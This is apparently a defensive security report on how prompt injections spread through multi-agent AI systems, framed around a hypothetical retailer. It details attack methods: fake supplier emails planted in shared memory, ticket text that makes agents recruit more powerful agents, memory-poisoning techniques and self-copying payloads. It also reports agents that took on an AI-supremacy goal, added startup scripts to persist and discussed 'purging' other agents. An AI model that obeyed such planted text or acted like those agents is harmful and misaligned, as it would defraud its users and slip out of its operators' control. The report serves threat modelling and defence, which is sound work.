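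A team that uses a cheap model to read emails and an expensive one to make decisions shouldn't expect the second to catch a payload that the first missed. The retailer's most exposed agents do fairly simple work, such as summarising emails, so a team would be tempted to choose a cheap model for them.

Claude-sonnet-4's perfect score also depended on the attacker's goal. Two other setups had no notification agent, so the malicious texts contained a request to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. With an orchestrator and an SQL agent, both running claude-sonnet-4, the explicit texts succeeded about once every 9 to 12 questions, and the implicit texts once every 78 to 500. The wording was almost identical to that of the email attacks, but in one log the SQL agent mistook the text for a genuine message blocking its request. The researchers hypothesize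 that training against phishing had made the model wary of suspicious email addresses.

In these setups, adding an orchestrator to a single agent changed E even though the attacker's goal stayed the same. For gpt-4.1 and the implicit texts, E fell from 167–250 to 42–63, so the attack became several times easier. For gemini-2.5-flash, E rose slightly on the larger databases. A team therefore can't work out how safe its system is by testing each agent alone, and a good result for one attacker goal is weak evidence of safety against another.

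All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are out of date. But a newer orchestrator still sees only what the agents below it report.

### From Prompt Infection to Mind Viruses

Researchers had already shown that agents could pass malicious text to each other. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari demonstrated prompts that spread through systems without an orchestrator by exploiting the agents' trust in one another. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied systems with an orchestrator. According to Naik and colleagues, the attackers got the orchestrator to send tasks to the wrong place and misuse tools until the system ran the attackers' code. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that nobody would choose today.

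*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models to study how far such text can travel. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. A mind virus spreads through persuasion in ordinary messages, so the receiving agent has to adopt the idea or goal before passing it on.

Their first experiment used six agents working on a shared software project. The researchers wrote an idea into one agent's instructions and let that agent do nothing except send messages. They tested two mostly benign ideas, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and of one country over others. To find wording that spread, they had a language model rewrite the instructions over several generations, using each version's scores. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file. An agent counted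 as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The benign ideas spread much more widely. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact marine biologists, which they had no way of doing. An attacker's request may therefore spread further if it sounds harmless than if it is openly hostile.

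In another run, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and adopted the AI supremacy agent's goals. They wrote manifestos, added a startup script to keep their message in place and sent a request to an internal address of the cloud service they ran on. The cloud request occurred in only one of 20 trials and did no real damage. In the trials with harmful ideas, agents fairly often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined. Some of these conversations were between agents that had started without those ideas.

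The ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass them to the rest. This arrangement is closer to the retailer's, where text from the email agent must go through the router to reach the payments agent. But the researchers had developed the wording on a network where the first agent could reach everyone, so an attacker who prepared for two steps might do better.

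A second experiment tested longer chains. After two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their contexts, so the idea could persist only in files. Any newly infected agent then met a fresh one, and this repeated for up to ten steps. By the same arithmetic as for the email worm, Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an idea that converts each agent with probability p to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others.

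Many ideas changed as they spread because each agent put them in its own words. A message about AI rights turned into a general practice of taking other minds seriously. A message about agents' dependence on American technology became a remark about the kind of computer they ran on. The most durable versions told each agent to copy some or all of the text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often did so. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less willing to replace its main instructions, so its payloads travelled in separate files.

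This dilution matters less for a payment fraud, because the payload has to survive only two handovers and no agent has to adopt a belief. The agents can rephrase the rest of the message without affecting the fraud, as long as the supplier's name, the amount and the account number arrive intact.

Harmful ideas spread less than benign ones, agents that already had a task were harder to convert than idle ones, and the stronger models resisted more often, with some exceptions. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

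The warning is easy to add and worth including, but it may not help against the packaging supplier's email, which contains no ideology and no request to spread anything. The experiments also began with an agent whose instructions the researchers had written, and the attacker considered in this report can't write an agent's instructions. The experiments therefore show what could happen after an attacker has thoroughly taken over one agent, but not how often an email or web page would achieve that.

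### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

The clearest example of delegation in a commercial product comes from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find other agents and ask them for help without a developer connecting them first. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an attacker could exploit this feature by writing a ticket. The Hacker News reported the finding in November 2025.

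Costello set up two standard agents. One could read and categorise tickets, and the other could create, read and change records. He then acted as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. In the description of his ticket, he wrote an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his own, and added that an agent unable to do this should look for another that could.

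When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise Costello's ticket, the agent read the description and recruited the second agent. The second agent fetched the confidential text and pasted it into the ticket, where Costello could see it. This worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email out record contents and to give a user administrator rights.

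As in OMNI-LEAK, the attacker used a more powerful person's access by waiting for that person to ask an ordinary question. But the attacker here didn't need to know which agents the company had, because a component called the Orchestrator searched for a suitable one, as it does for legitimate tasks.

Three default settings made this possible. The available models supported searching for other agents, the software put agents on the same chat channel into one team, and it made each new agent visible to its team. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. He advises companies to split agents into small teams and to have a person approve each use of a powerful tool. According to AppOmni, these attacks succeed only when the tools run without such approval, as all of the retailer's tools do.

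AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, and Costello gives no success rate. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of commercial agents, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident. His demonstration still shows that even an agent that can only read and categorise tickets needs a thorough review if it can ask a more powerful agent for help.

### Protocol pivoting, and whether it is anything new

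In the examples so far, one company controls all of the agents. Agents can also pass tasks to agents outside the company through standards such as the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, contrasts it with MCP, the standard for connecting an agent to its tools. An application controls the MCP servers it uses, but an agent at the other end of an A2A connection is an independent peer. It doesn't reveal its internal state, so the sender can't check what it does with the data and authority it receives.

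Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that move from one such standard to another. He describes four steps:

1. A malicious instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
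4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

Syed argues that defences designed for one protocol at a time will miss this movement. His document is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, a working paper that the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes and advises people to cite only as work in progress. It describes the pattern in a few sentences and reports no experiment on it.

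In October, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* that Syed had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. An agent that receives a malicious instruction may pass it on as a normal task. The next agent then carries out a request that it might have refused from an outsider.

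The article gives severity scores for two of the flaws. One, in a Rapid7 tool, scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The other, in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, scored 8. A component that fetched web addresses could follow a redirect to an internal network address without properly checking the destination. This kind of flaw, called server-side request forgery, was known long before AI agents existed. Google fixed it by listing the permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones.

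Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about the cause, since every version combines a prompt injection with Hardy's confused deputy. The Google flaw also supports his view, since the fix would work the same way whether the bad address came from an agent, a person or a conventional script.

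Test suites often cover only one agent protocol, which leaves the boundary between protocols untested. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares MCP, A2A and two other protocols, and finds that they differ in trust, authentication and validation. The paper warns that combining them could let an attacker relay a request through one protocol to exploit another. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) studies data that passes from a tool's result into a message to a remote agent. It reports that MCPHunt tracks data between MCP servers, while A2ASecBench tests attacks on the stages of A2A.

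The retailer doesn't use A2A yet. If it later let the router order boxes from a supplier's agent, the channel table would need a row for that agent's replies. The "who can write to it" column would have to include the supplier, the supplier's customers and anyone else whose text the supplier's agent reads. The retailer could ask the supplier for that list but couldn't check the answer.

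## How a payload persists in shared memory and files

Suppose the retailer gets another email from someone posing as its packaging supplier. This one gives a new bank account and mentions that invoices may show the old one for another month or two. It doesn't request a payment, so the router does nothing. But the email agent writes a summary to shared memory after every task, and this summary contains the new account number. Three weeks later, the real supplier sends an invoice. The router searches shared memory for anything relevant, finds the summary and orders a payment to the attacker's account.

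In the previous attacks, agents passed a payload along while they worked on a task. In this attack, the payload stays in a store until a genuine invoice triggers it.

### The life of a memory entry

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, acting on the result, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. The table uses slightly different stages to show where the supplier email loses information about its origin.

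| Stage | What happens to the email | What the attacker needs | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The email agent includes the change of bank in its summary | A claim that seems worth keeping | Whether the retailer or a stranger wanted it kept |
| Summarising | The email shrinks to a sentence or two | An account number that survives the shortening | The sender's address, the exact wording and any hidden text |
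| Storing | The software files the entry under the email agent's login and may merge it with older entries | Nobody who deletes it | Which part of a merged entry came from which source |
| Retrieving | A search for text similar to the real invoice returns the entry | A later task on the same subject, and few better matches | The other text that surrounded the claim |
| Placing in context | The software adds the entry to what the router reads | A model that acts on it | The difference between the retailer's own knowledge and an outsider's claim |
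| Rewriting | The router records that it paid the supplier at the new account | Nothing more | The link to the original email |

After the last stage, the account number appears in the router's entry about a completed payment, where it looks more reliable than it did in the email.

The first stage varies most between systems. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write to its long-term memory:

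- The agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something. The instruction may be on a web page, but the model can treat it as the user's.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything relevant. The attacker only has to write something that looks relevant.
- The software condenses a long conversation when the context is nearly full or the session ends. A claim that the attacker repeats often may seem important enough to keep.
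- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. If the attacker got an extra step into the task, that step becomes part of the procedure.

The retailer's agents save a summary after every task, so the attacker only has to get a claim into one of those summaries, without having to trigger a save.

An agent can also make a claim sound more certain when saving it to memory. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after someone edited the notes. At the retailer, an agent could record "the sender says the supplier has changed banks" as "the supplier has changed banks".

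Retrieval usually depends on similarity. MemoryOS, a memory system that Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, chose as their main target, first groups entries by topic. It then scores each group g against a new question q, roughly as follows:

s(q, g) = λ · cos(E(q), E(g)) + (1 − λ) · k(q, g)

E gives each text a position according to its meaning, and cos measures how close two texts are in meaning, as in the Copilot search that EchoLeak exploited. k measures how many keywords the two texts share, and λ sets the balance between the two measures. The formula does not take into account who wrote an entry. MemoryOS picks the groups with the highest scores and takes the closest entries from them.

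### Delayed harm, and harm to other customers

The attacker can abandon the fake supplier's email address as soon as the summary is in memory. Dash and colleagues point out that an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context every time it takes effect, while a memory attack needs only one successful write. The harm then occurs in a task that the attacker didn't start and may know nothing about.

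This also makes the attack hard to recognise. The email contains no request for money, and the payment is supported by a genuine invoice and a note from the retailer's own memory. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines one exchange at a time can't cover both the start and the end of such an attack.

One customer's text can affect another's task because the router uses a single memory for everyone. Suppose an attacker tells the chat agent that the manufacturer has recalled a certain kettle and that buyers don't have to send it back. The chat agent repeats this in its summary. A week later, a different customer asks for a refund on the same kettle. The router's search finds the summary because it is about the same kettle, and the router orders a refund without waiting for the return. If the attacker has bought several kettles from other accounts, they can now claim refunds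 on those too.

The retailer lets logged-in customers ask only about their own orders. This rule doesn't help here because the second customer is who they claim to be and asks about their own order, while the false information comes from the router's memory.

### Planting entries by using the agent normally

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, the best-known demonstration of a payload persisting in an agent's memory. The attacker has no direct access to the memory and only sends the agent queries, as any user would. MINJA targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, then look up similar cases as examples for the next question.

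In one test, an attacker tries to make an agent return patient B's data when asked about patient A. The attacker asks normal questions about A, adding a claim that A's records are now under B. The agent works the claim into its reasoning, and the software saves the result. The attacker then repeats the questions, including less of the claim each time. The agent still substitutes B for A because it finds its earlier answers and uses them as examples. Eventually the memory contains ordinary questions about A with reasoning that leads to B, and the agent copies that reasoning when someone else asks about A.

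Dong and colleagues tested agents that handle medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted the intended reasoning, and 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject produced it. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old.

Two conditions helped the attack. All users shared one memory, an assumption Dong and colleagues state and describe as common. The memories also started nearly empty, with four entries in the medical agent's and none in the others. Ordinary users then added 30 or 50 questions, while the attacker asked 10 or 15, each in several versions. The attacker therefore wrote a large share of the stored entries.

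The researchers tested this by varying the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. On one set of medical records, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other set, and in the online shop, it stayed above 80%. They suspect the first set differed because its questions are short and very similar from patient to patient, so harmless entries compete with the planted ones. Customer service requests are often short and similar too, which might give a busy retailer some protection. But its memory could hold many thousands of entries, and a test that stops at 100 can't show what would happen at that scale.

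InjecMEM needs only one message to plant an entry in an agent's memory. The first part of the message contains many words that people use when asking about a certain topic, so that searches on the topic will find the entry. The second part is a string that the attacker computes from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The string is meant to make the model give a chosen answer wherever the entry appears in a long context.

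Tian and colleagues filled MemoryOS with conversations on 19 subjects, drawn from a collection of 944, then planted one message and asked about 50 questions on its topic. MemoryOS retrieved the message for 46.5% of the questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 35.6% of them. With MemGPT, another memory system, the model gave the attacker's answer to 18.1%. Retrieval became less likely as the store grew. On average, MemoryOS found the message for 61.4% of first questions on a topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50. The researchers added no new conversations on the target topic apart from the test questions, so a real store would probably have contained more messages competing with the planted one for retrieval.

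The main version of the attack also requires the attacker and later users to share a memory store. In a second version, which doesn't require this, a compromised tool returns an email that contains the payload, and the victim's own agent saves it to memory. Repairing the tool doesn't remove the saved entry.

Most outsiders would find InjecMEM harder to use than these numbers suggest. The main tests used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a string computed for it failed on the 3B and 14B versions. A string computed for two versions together worked on others in the family, so an attacker may not need the exact model. They do need the weights of a closely related model, which would be difficult to get if the retailer uses a closed one. The string must also be stored word for word, so it probably wouldn't survive being summarised in the retailer's shared memory, though it could survive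 in chat notes that quote the customer. The chosen answer in the tests was just an insult, so they show control over a reply but don't show a harmful tool call.

### Saving freely and retrieving automatically

How an agent uses its memory can matter as much as the attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) traced planted text through 155 multi-session tasks. All five memory systems it tested were vulnerable, but the effects differed widely.

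Dash and colleagues examined two agent systems in more detail, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their attacker can't talk to the agent as a user and has to put the payload in something the agent reads, such as a document or an email. Across 3,240 test cases, they measured how often the agent saved the payload and how often a saved payload affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded from start to finish:

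| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| An instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until the software keeps it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
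| A false fact without any instruction | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| A made-up record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| An extra step in a reusable procedure | Does not apply | Does not apply | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Both systems use the same model, so their differences come from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily. It also loads its memory into the developer's instructions at the start of each session, so a planted entry is always in the context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, and the agent often doesn't. The retailer's router is between the two, because it searches memory at the start of every task but reads only the closest matches.

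Dash and colleagues tested private memories and excluded stores that several users share, so these figures don't show how often one customer's text would affect another customer. In describing the tests, they also don't say how full the memories were at the start. That matters more for OpenClaw, where a search ranks each entry against the others. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers gave the payload to the model directly, in a block labelled as untrusted. An agent that fetched the same text through its normal tools might behave differently.

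### What a summary can carry forward

A summary would probably destroy InjecMEM's computed string, but it can preserve a false claim, as the supplier example shows. It may also preserve an influence that isn't a claim. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostility survives summarisation.

Researchers simulated 200 pairs of forum discussions in which agents replied one after another. The only planned difference within each pair was whether the first agent was instructed to be hostile or constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions, and each read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering. A classifier scored texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores under 0.5 counted as safe.

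Every summary passed, but later messages had an average toxicity of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. In one example, the summary left out the insults but still described a confrontation, and the next agent responded with hostility.

The summary can't explain all of this difference, because the agents also saw the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097 instead of 0.140. Measured as the average rise over all later messages, the effect of the summary alone was 0.012. The first result came from gpt-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between hostile and constructive starts was only 0.015, less than two standard errors from zero, so the effect evidently depends a lot on the model.

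The paper's claim that at least 99% of the summaries would still pass if the limit were 0.03 looks wrong. If that were true of the discussions with a hostile start, and the remaining summaries scored below 0.5, the average score could be no higher than about 0.035, but the reported average is 0.085. This doesn't affect the main result, which uses the limit of 0.5.

The timing of the clean-up made a large difference. Removing hostile text before the software summarised it reduced the gap to below 0.001. Cleaning or blocking the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086 to 0.103, since the words that a classifier would have recognised were already gone.

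The simulation had no long-term store or search, and toxicity is very different from payment fraud, but something similar could happen at the retailer. If a visitor complains for an hour about broken promises, the saved summary might describe a loyal customer whom the company has let down several times. The router may then be more generous with the next refund, even though the summary contains no instruction or bank account.

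### Files that people pass between assistants

A payload can spread even if every assistant has its own memory and none can message another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study from September, simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant running in OpenClaw. The people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, and passed some of these files to each other. The researchers put a payload in one file and left everything else clean. It could then spread in four steps:

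1. An assistant reads the file for its user and saves the attacker's goal in its memory.
2. The user later asks for an unrelated document, and the assistant adds the payload to it.
3. The user gives the document to a colleague.
4. The colleague's assistant reads the document and saves the goal in its own memory.

Unlike the email worm, this payload travels in files that people share for their own reasons. The attacker's goals ranged from creating a preference for a brand of cola to getting the attacker's software run repeatedly.

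| Model | Runs in which the payload reached at least one assistant | Runs with a chain of at least two assistants | Runs with a chain of at least four | Average share of assistants that saved the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

Assistants usually saved the goal after reading a file with the payload. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 69% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro always did. When a chain broke, it was more often because an assistant left the payload out of the next file it wrote.

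The researchers also ran larger simulations with 30 people and three poisoned files. Depending on the model, the payload reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. The researchers had arranged the file sharing to keep an outbreak from dying out, with most assistants within three handovers of a poisoned file, so these percentages aren't estimates for a typical office. In one run, a single document kept infecting assistants over 41 time steps. Fourteen assistants picked up the payload directly from it, and it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections, including those passed on by other assistants. Resetting an assistant's memory wouldn't have ended the outbreak, because its user could give it the same document again.

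The main results depend on a service that the attacker runs on the internet. Infected assistants follow an instruction to send their new documents to this service, which returns each one with a fresh copy of the payload, correcting any mistakes the assistant made in copying it. The attacker also gets to keep the documents, and 96% to 100% of the infected assistants sent some. An assistant that can't contact unknown websites can't take part in this version of the attack.

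Without the service, the payload spread less. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an average of 21% of assistants saved both the goal and enough of the instructions to pass it on. The payload reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third assistant in 12%.

For some models, finding wording that spread well took a lot of work. The researchers ran 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna and stopped after 571 for Grok 4.6, when chains of two occurred in about 20% of runs. They did not attempt the strongest available models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites evidence from outside their simulation. OpenAI reported in September that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during adversarial training of its own models, though it saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls.

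A diagram of the retailer's own software therefore can't show every channel. An employee might save one of the web research agent's reports and later ask a personal AI assistant to turn it into a purchasing plan. That data flow doesn't appear in the code or configuration, because the employee moves the text between the two systems. To find such flows, the team has to ask staff which agent-written files they use and what else reads them.

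An honest employee at a supplier may send a price list that their assistant wrote after reading an infected document. The "who can write to it" column for attachments should therefore include such assistants and, as with a supplier's agent, anyone whose text they read. The column should also list the files the retailer sends out, because a payload in one could come back in a customer's or supplier's reply after the retailer has cleaned its own memory.

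### What to record for each store

Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for long-term memory. The system should check who may write an entry, show where the entry came from, limit who can retrieve it, allow a return to an earlier state, and verify that a deletion worked. Before it can judge a store against requirements like these, a team has to know how the store works now. The retailer's answers might look like this:

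| Store | Writers | Readers | Retention | Deletion | Can the team trace derived entries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | All six agents, repeating text from their sources | Router | Until someone deletes the entry | Developers, one entry at a time | No, each entry names only the agent that wrote it |
| Customer database | Shoppers, chat agent, records agent | Records agent | As long as the customer record | Staff, one field at a time | Only for fields copied straight from a form |
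| Mailbox | Anyone with the address, and the tools they write with | Email agent | Until someone deletes the message | Staff, but summaries stay in shared memory | No, summaries don't identify the message |
| Shared folder | Staff, who add files from agents and suppliers | Staff and their own AI assistants | No limit | Staff, but other copies may exist | No |

The shared folder wasn't in the retailer's channel table, because none of the six agents uses it. It came up when the team asked staff about files.

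The last column determines how well the retailer could clean up after an attack. Suppose an employee discovers the fake supplier's email and deletes both the message and the email agent's summary. The router's entry about the payment still contains the attacker's account number, and the router may retrieve that entry when the next invoice arrives. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment with agents that learned new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful originals restored little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

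To find derived entries, the software would have to save a list of everything in the agent's context whenever the agent writes to memory. The list shows everything that could have influenced an entry, including sources that had no effect. If the router reads five old entries before it writes a new one, all five go on the list. A search for everything derived from one bad email may therefore return a large part of the store, and someone will have to decide how much of it to delete.

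The record should also include backups. Restoring an old copy of the memory can remove a payload only if the copy is older than the payload. Lin and colleagues note that it can also conflict with a deletion request made after the copy. If a customer asked the retailer last week to erase their data, restoring a copy from last month would bring the data back.

The team should also compare how long each store keeps entries with how long the logs last. The retailer deletes its logs after 90 days but keeps shared memory indefinitely. If the fake supplier's email has also been deleted, the entry in memory may be the only trace of it after three months.

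## How to trace a path from an input to a harmful action

The fake supplier's email passed through the email agent, shared memory, the router and the payments agent before any money moved. The channel table lists each part of that route separately. Tracing connects the entries to show which harmful actions an outsider's text can lead to.

Programmers already trace such paths in ordinary software using taint analysis. A tool marks data from chosen sources, follows it through the program and reports every sink it reaches. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI, 2022) notes that the technique has found malicious data flows in Android apps.

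Text is harder to trace through an agent than through an ordinary program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that a model may rewrite or summarise outside text, or use it to choose its next tool, so the sink may never receive a recognisable copy. The paper presents a tool that reconstructs such influence after a run. A team that is still planning can make the worst-case assumption that once an agent has read marked text, everything it then writes or does is marked too.

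### From the channel table to a graph

A directed graph is a set of items joined by arrows. For the retailer, the items are the outside sources, agents, stores and sinks. An arrow means that text can pass along it, or that an agent can take the action it points to. The arrows come from the channel table. They run from each writer to the source, from the source to its readers, and from each reader to its sinks.

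The team should draw an arrow even if the developer's instructions forbid the transfer, because the model might not follow them. The team can leave an arrow out only if the software makes the transfer impossible.

### The tracing algorithm

1. Give each source that an outsider can write to its own mark, such as "email" or "web".
2. Copy the marks on each item along every arrow that leaves it, including arrows into and out of stores.
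3. Next to each new mark, record which item it came from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds no marks.
5. List the marks on each sink, and follow the records backwards to find the path.

In notation, the algorithm finds the smallest sets of marks that satisfy this equation for every item v:

M(v) = S(v) ∪ ⋃ M(u), over all arrows u → v

M(v) is the set of marks on v, and S(v) is the mark that v starts with, if any. The procedure always stops, even when there are loops such as the one between the router and shared memory, because it never removes a mark and there is a finite number to add.

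It is important to record the paths as well as the end points. CMU SEI warns that taint analysis can merge all the routes between a source and a sink, so that a harmless route hides a malicious one. For example, the retailer emails customers' details every day when it confirms their orders, so the result "customer data reaches outgoing email" would look normal on its own.

### The retailer's result

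The retailer's team uses five marks: email (including attachments and calendar entries), chat, web, form and payment reference. The payment reference mark covers the names and references that people type when they pay, which the payment provider includes in its responses.

| Round | New marks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each mark reaches its first reader or store: the email, chat, web research and payments agents, and the customer database for "form" |
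| 2 | The router and shared memory get every mark except "form". The customer database gets "chat", and the records agent gets "form". Four sinks get their first mark: outgoing email, replies to customers, web requests and payments |
| 3 | The router passes its four marks to the email, web research, records and payments agents. The records agent passes "form" to the router, shared memory and record changes |
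| 4 | The email, web research and payments agents get "form". Record changes and the customer database now have all five marks, and outgoing email, web requests and payments have all but "form" |
| 5 | Outgoing email, web requests and payments get "form" |
| 6 | None |

Of the 25 combinations of five sources and five sinks, 21 have a path. The router reads from and sends instructions to nearly every part of the system, so any text that reaches it can go almost anywhere.

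The exceptions are the replies to customers, which have only the "chat" mark. But the chat agent answers logged-in customers' questions about their orders, and the diagram has no arrow that brings it the order details. The team has to find out where those details come from. If they come from the router, all 25 combinations have a path.

The trace also reveals a route to payments that avoids the router's reports. A payment reference goes straight from the provider's response to the payments agent. The router still has to start that agent, but an ordinary refund would be enough to make it do so.

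When every node in the graph can reach every other, the graph is a poor guide to which channels matter most. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a channel's exposure (whether an attacker can get text into it) from its criticality (how much depends on it). Tracing measures only exposure. In the paper's simulations with open-weight models, the top 20% of channels between agents accounted for over half of the successful attacks on average.

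MESA estimates criticality without running any attacks. It uses the shape of the graph, such as whether a message can take another route, and how far accuracy falls when a channel is missing or carries only filler. Li and colleagues also tried the distance to the nearest sink, but it didn't improve the ranking enough to be worth including, so the shortest path on the retailer's graph isn't necessarily the most dangerous. The attacks Li and colleagues tested aimed to make a system give a wrong answer or take an unauthorised action, so their figures don't directly measure how much money could be stolen.

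### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A single mark on the payments sink is enough to cause concern, because a payment can do harm by itself. Data theft needs more: the attacker's text has to meet private data somewhere, and the data needs a way out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
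- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could let an agent read public bug reports that anyone can write, read private code and publish proposed changes. He argues that the reliable protection is to remove one of these three abilities, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. He is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and says elsewhere that in application security even "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

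The trifecta covers theft of data, so it misses an agent that pays a false invoice without revealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it with a wider test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
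- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Meta uses a hypothetical email assistant to show how to limit an agent to two of the three. It could read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), work without access to anything sensitive (A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (A and B).

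An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. It might start with internet access but no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The retailer's whole system is a background process.

### Three agents that pass alone and fail together

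The retailer's email agent fails both tests by itself. It reads strangers' messages, can search other customers' mail and can send email. Three of the other agents look safer if a reviewer checks each one separately and treats everything from inside the company as trusted:

| Agent | A: untrustworthy inputs | B: sensitive access | C: change or communicate | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | Yes, web pages | No | Yes, web requests | Passes |
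| Router | No, only internal messages | Yes, customer details from the records agent | Yes, orders to other agents | Passes |
| Customer records | No, only orders and database entries | Yes, the customer database | Yes, record changes | Passes |
| All three together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |

Suppose a planted page claims that a manufacturer needs to contact everyone who bought a certain kettle. The web research agent reports this, and the router asks the records agent for a list of the buyers. The router then gives the list to the web research agent and tells it to submit the list on the manufacturer's website. The web request sends the customers' details outside the system, even though each agent has stayed within its permissions.

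The reviewer's mistake is in column A. The router and the records agent already have outsiders' marks from the trace, so both have all three properties. The team should therefore fill in the columns from the finished trace. For data theft, it should run the algorithm again with a "private data" mark on the customer database and the mailbox. Any agent that has both this mark and an outsider's mark, and can send data outside the company, completes the trifecta.

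Stride's *Observability and composition*, a consultancy's blog post, makes the same point with a pair of agents much like Nguyen and colleagues', in which one reads private data and the other sends email. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point formally. If two capabilities are harmless separately but together unlock a forbidden third, two agents with one each can both pass a check and still reach the forbidden capability together. The paper presents the example as deliberately minimal and emphasizes that, as a consequence, checking each part gives no formal guarantee about the whole. The proof also shows why the second run is necessary, since an arrow between two items can't show that both are needed together.

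Meta applies its rule per session, which leaves another gap. A new session begins with a fresh context, and each of the retailer's agents has its own context. Read literally, the rule would apply to each agent separately, and the supplier's email and the payment three weeks later would count as unrelated. In a multi-agent system, the rule has to cover the whole path, including any time the payload is in a store.

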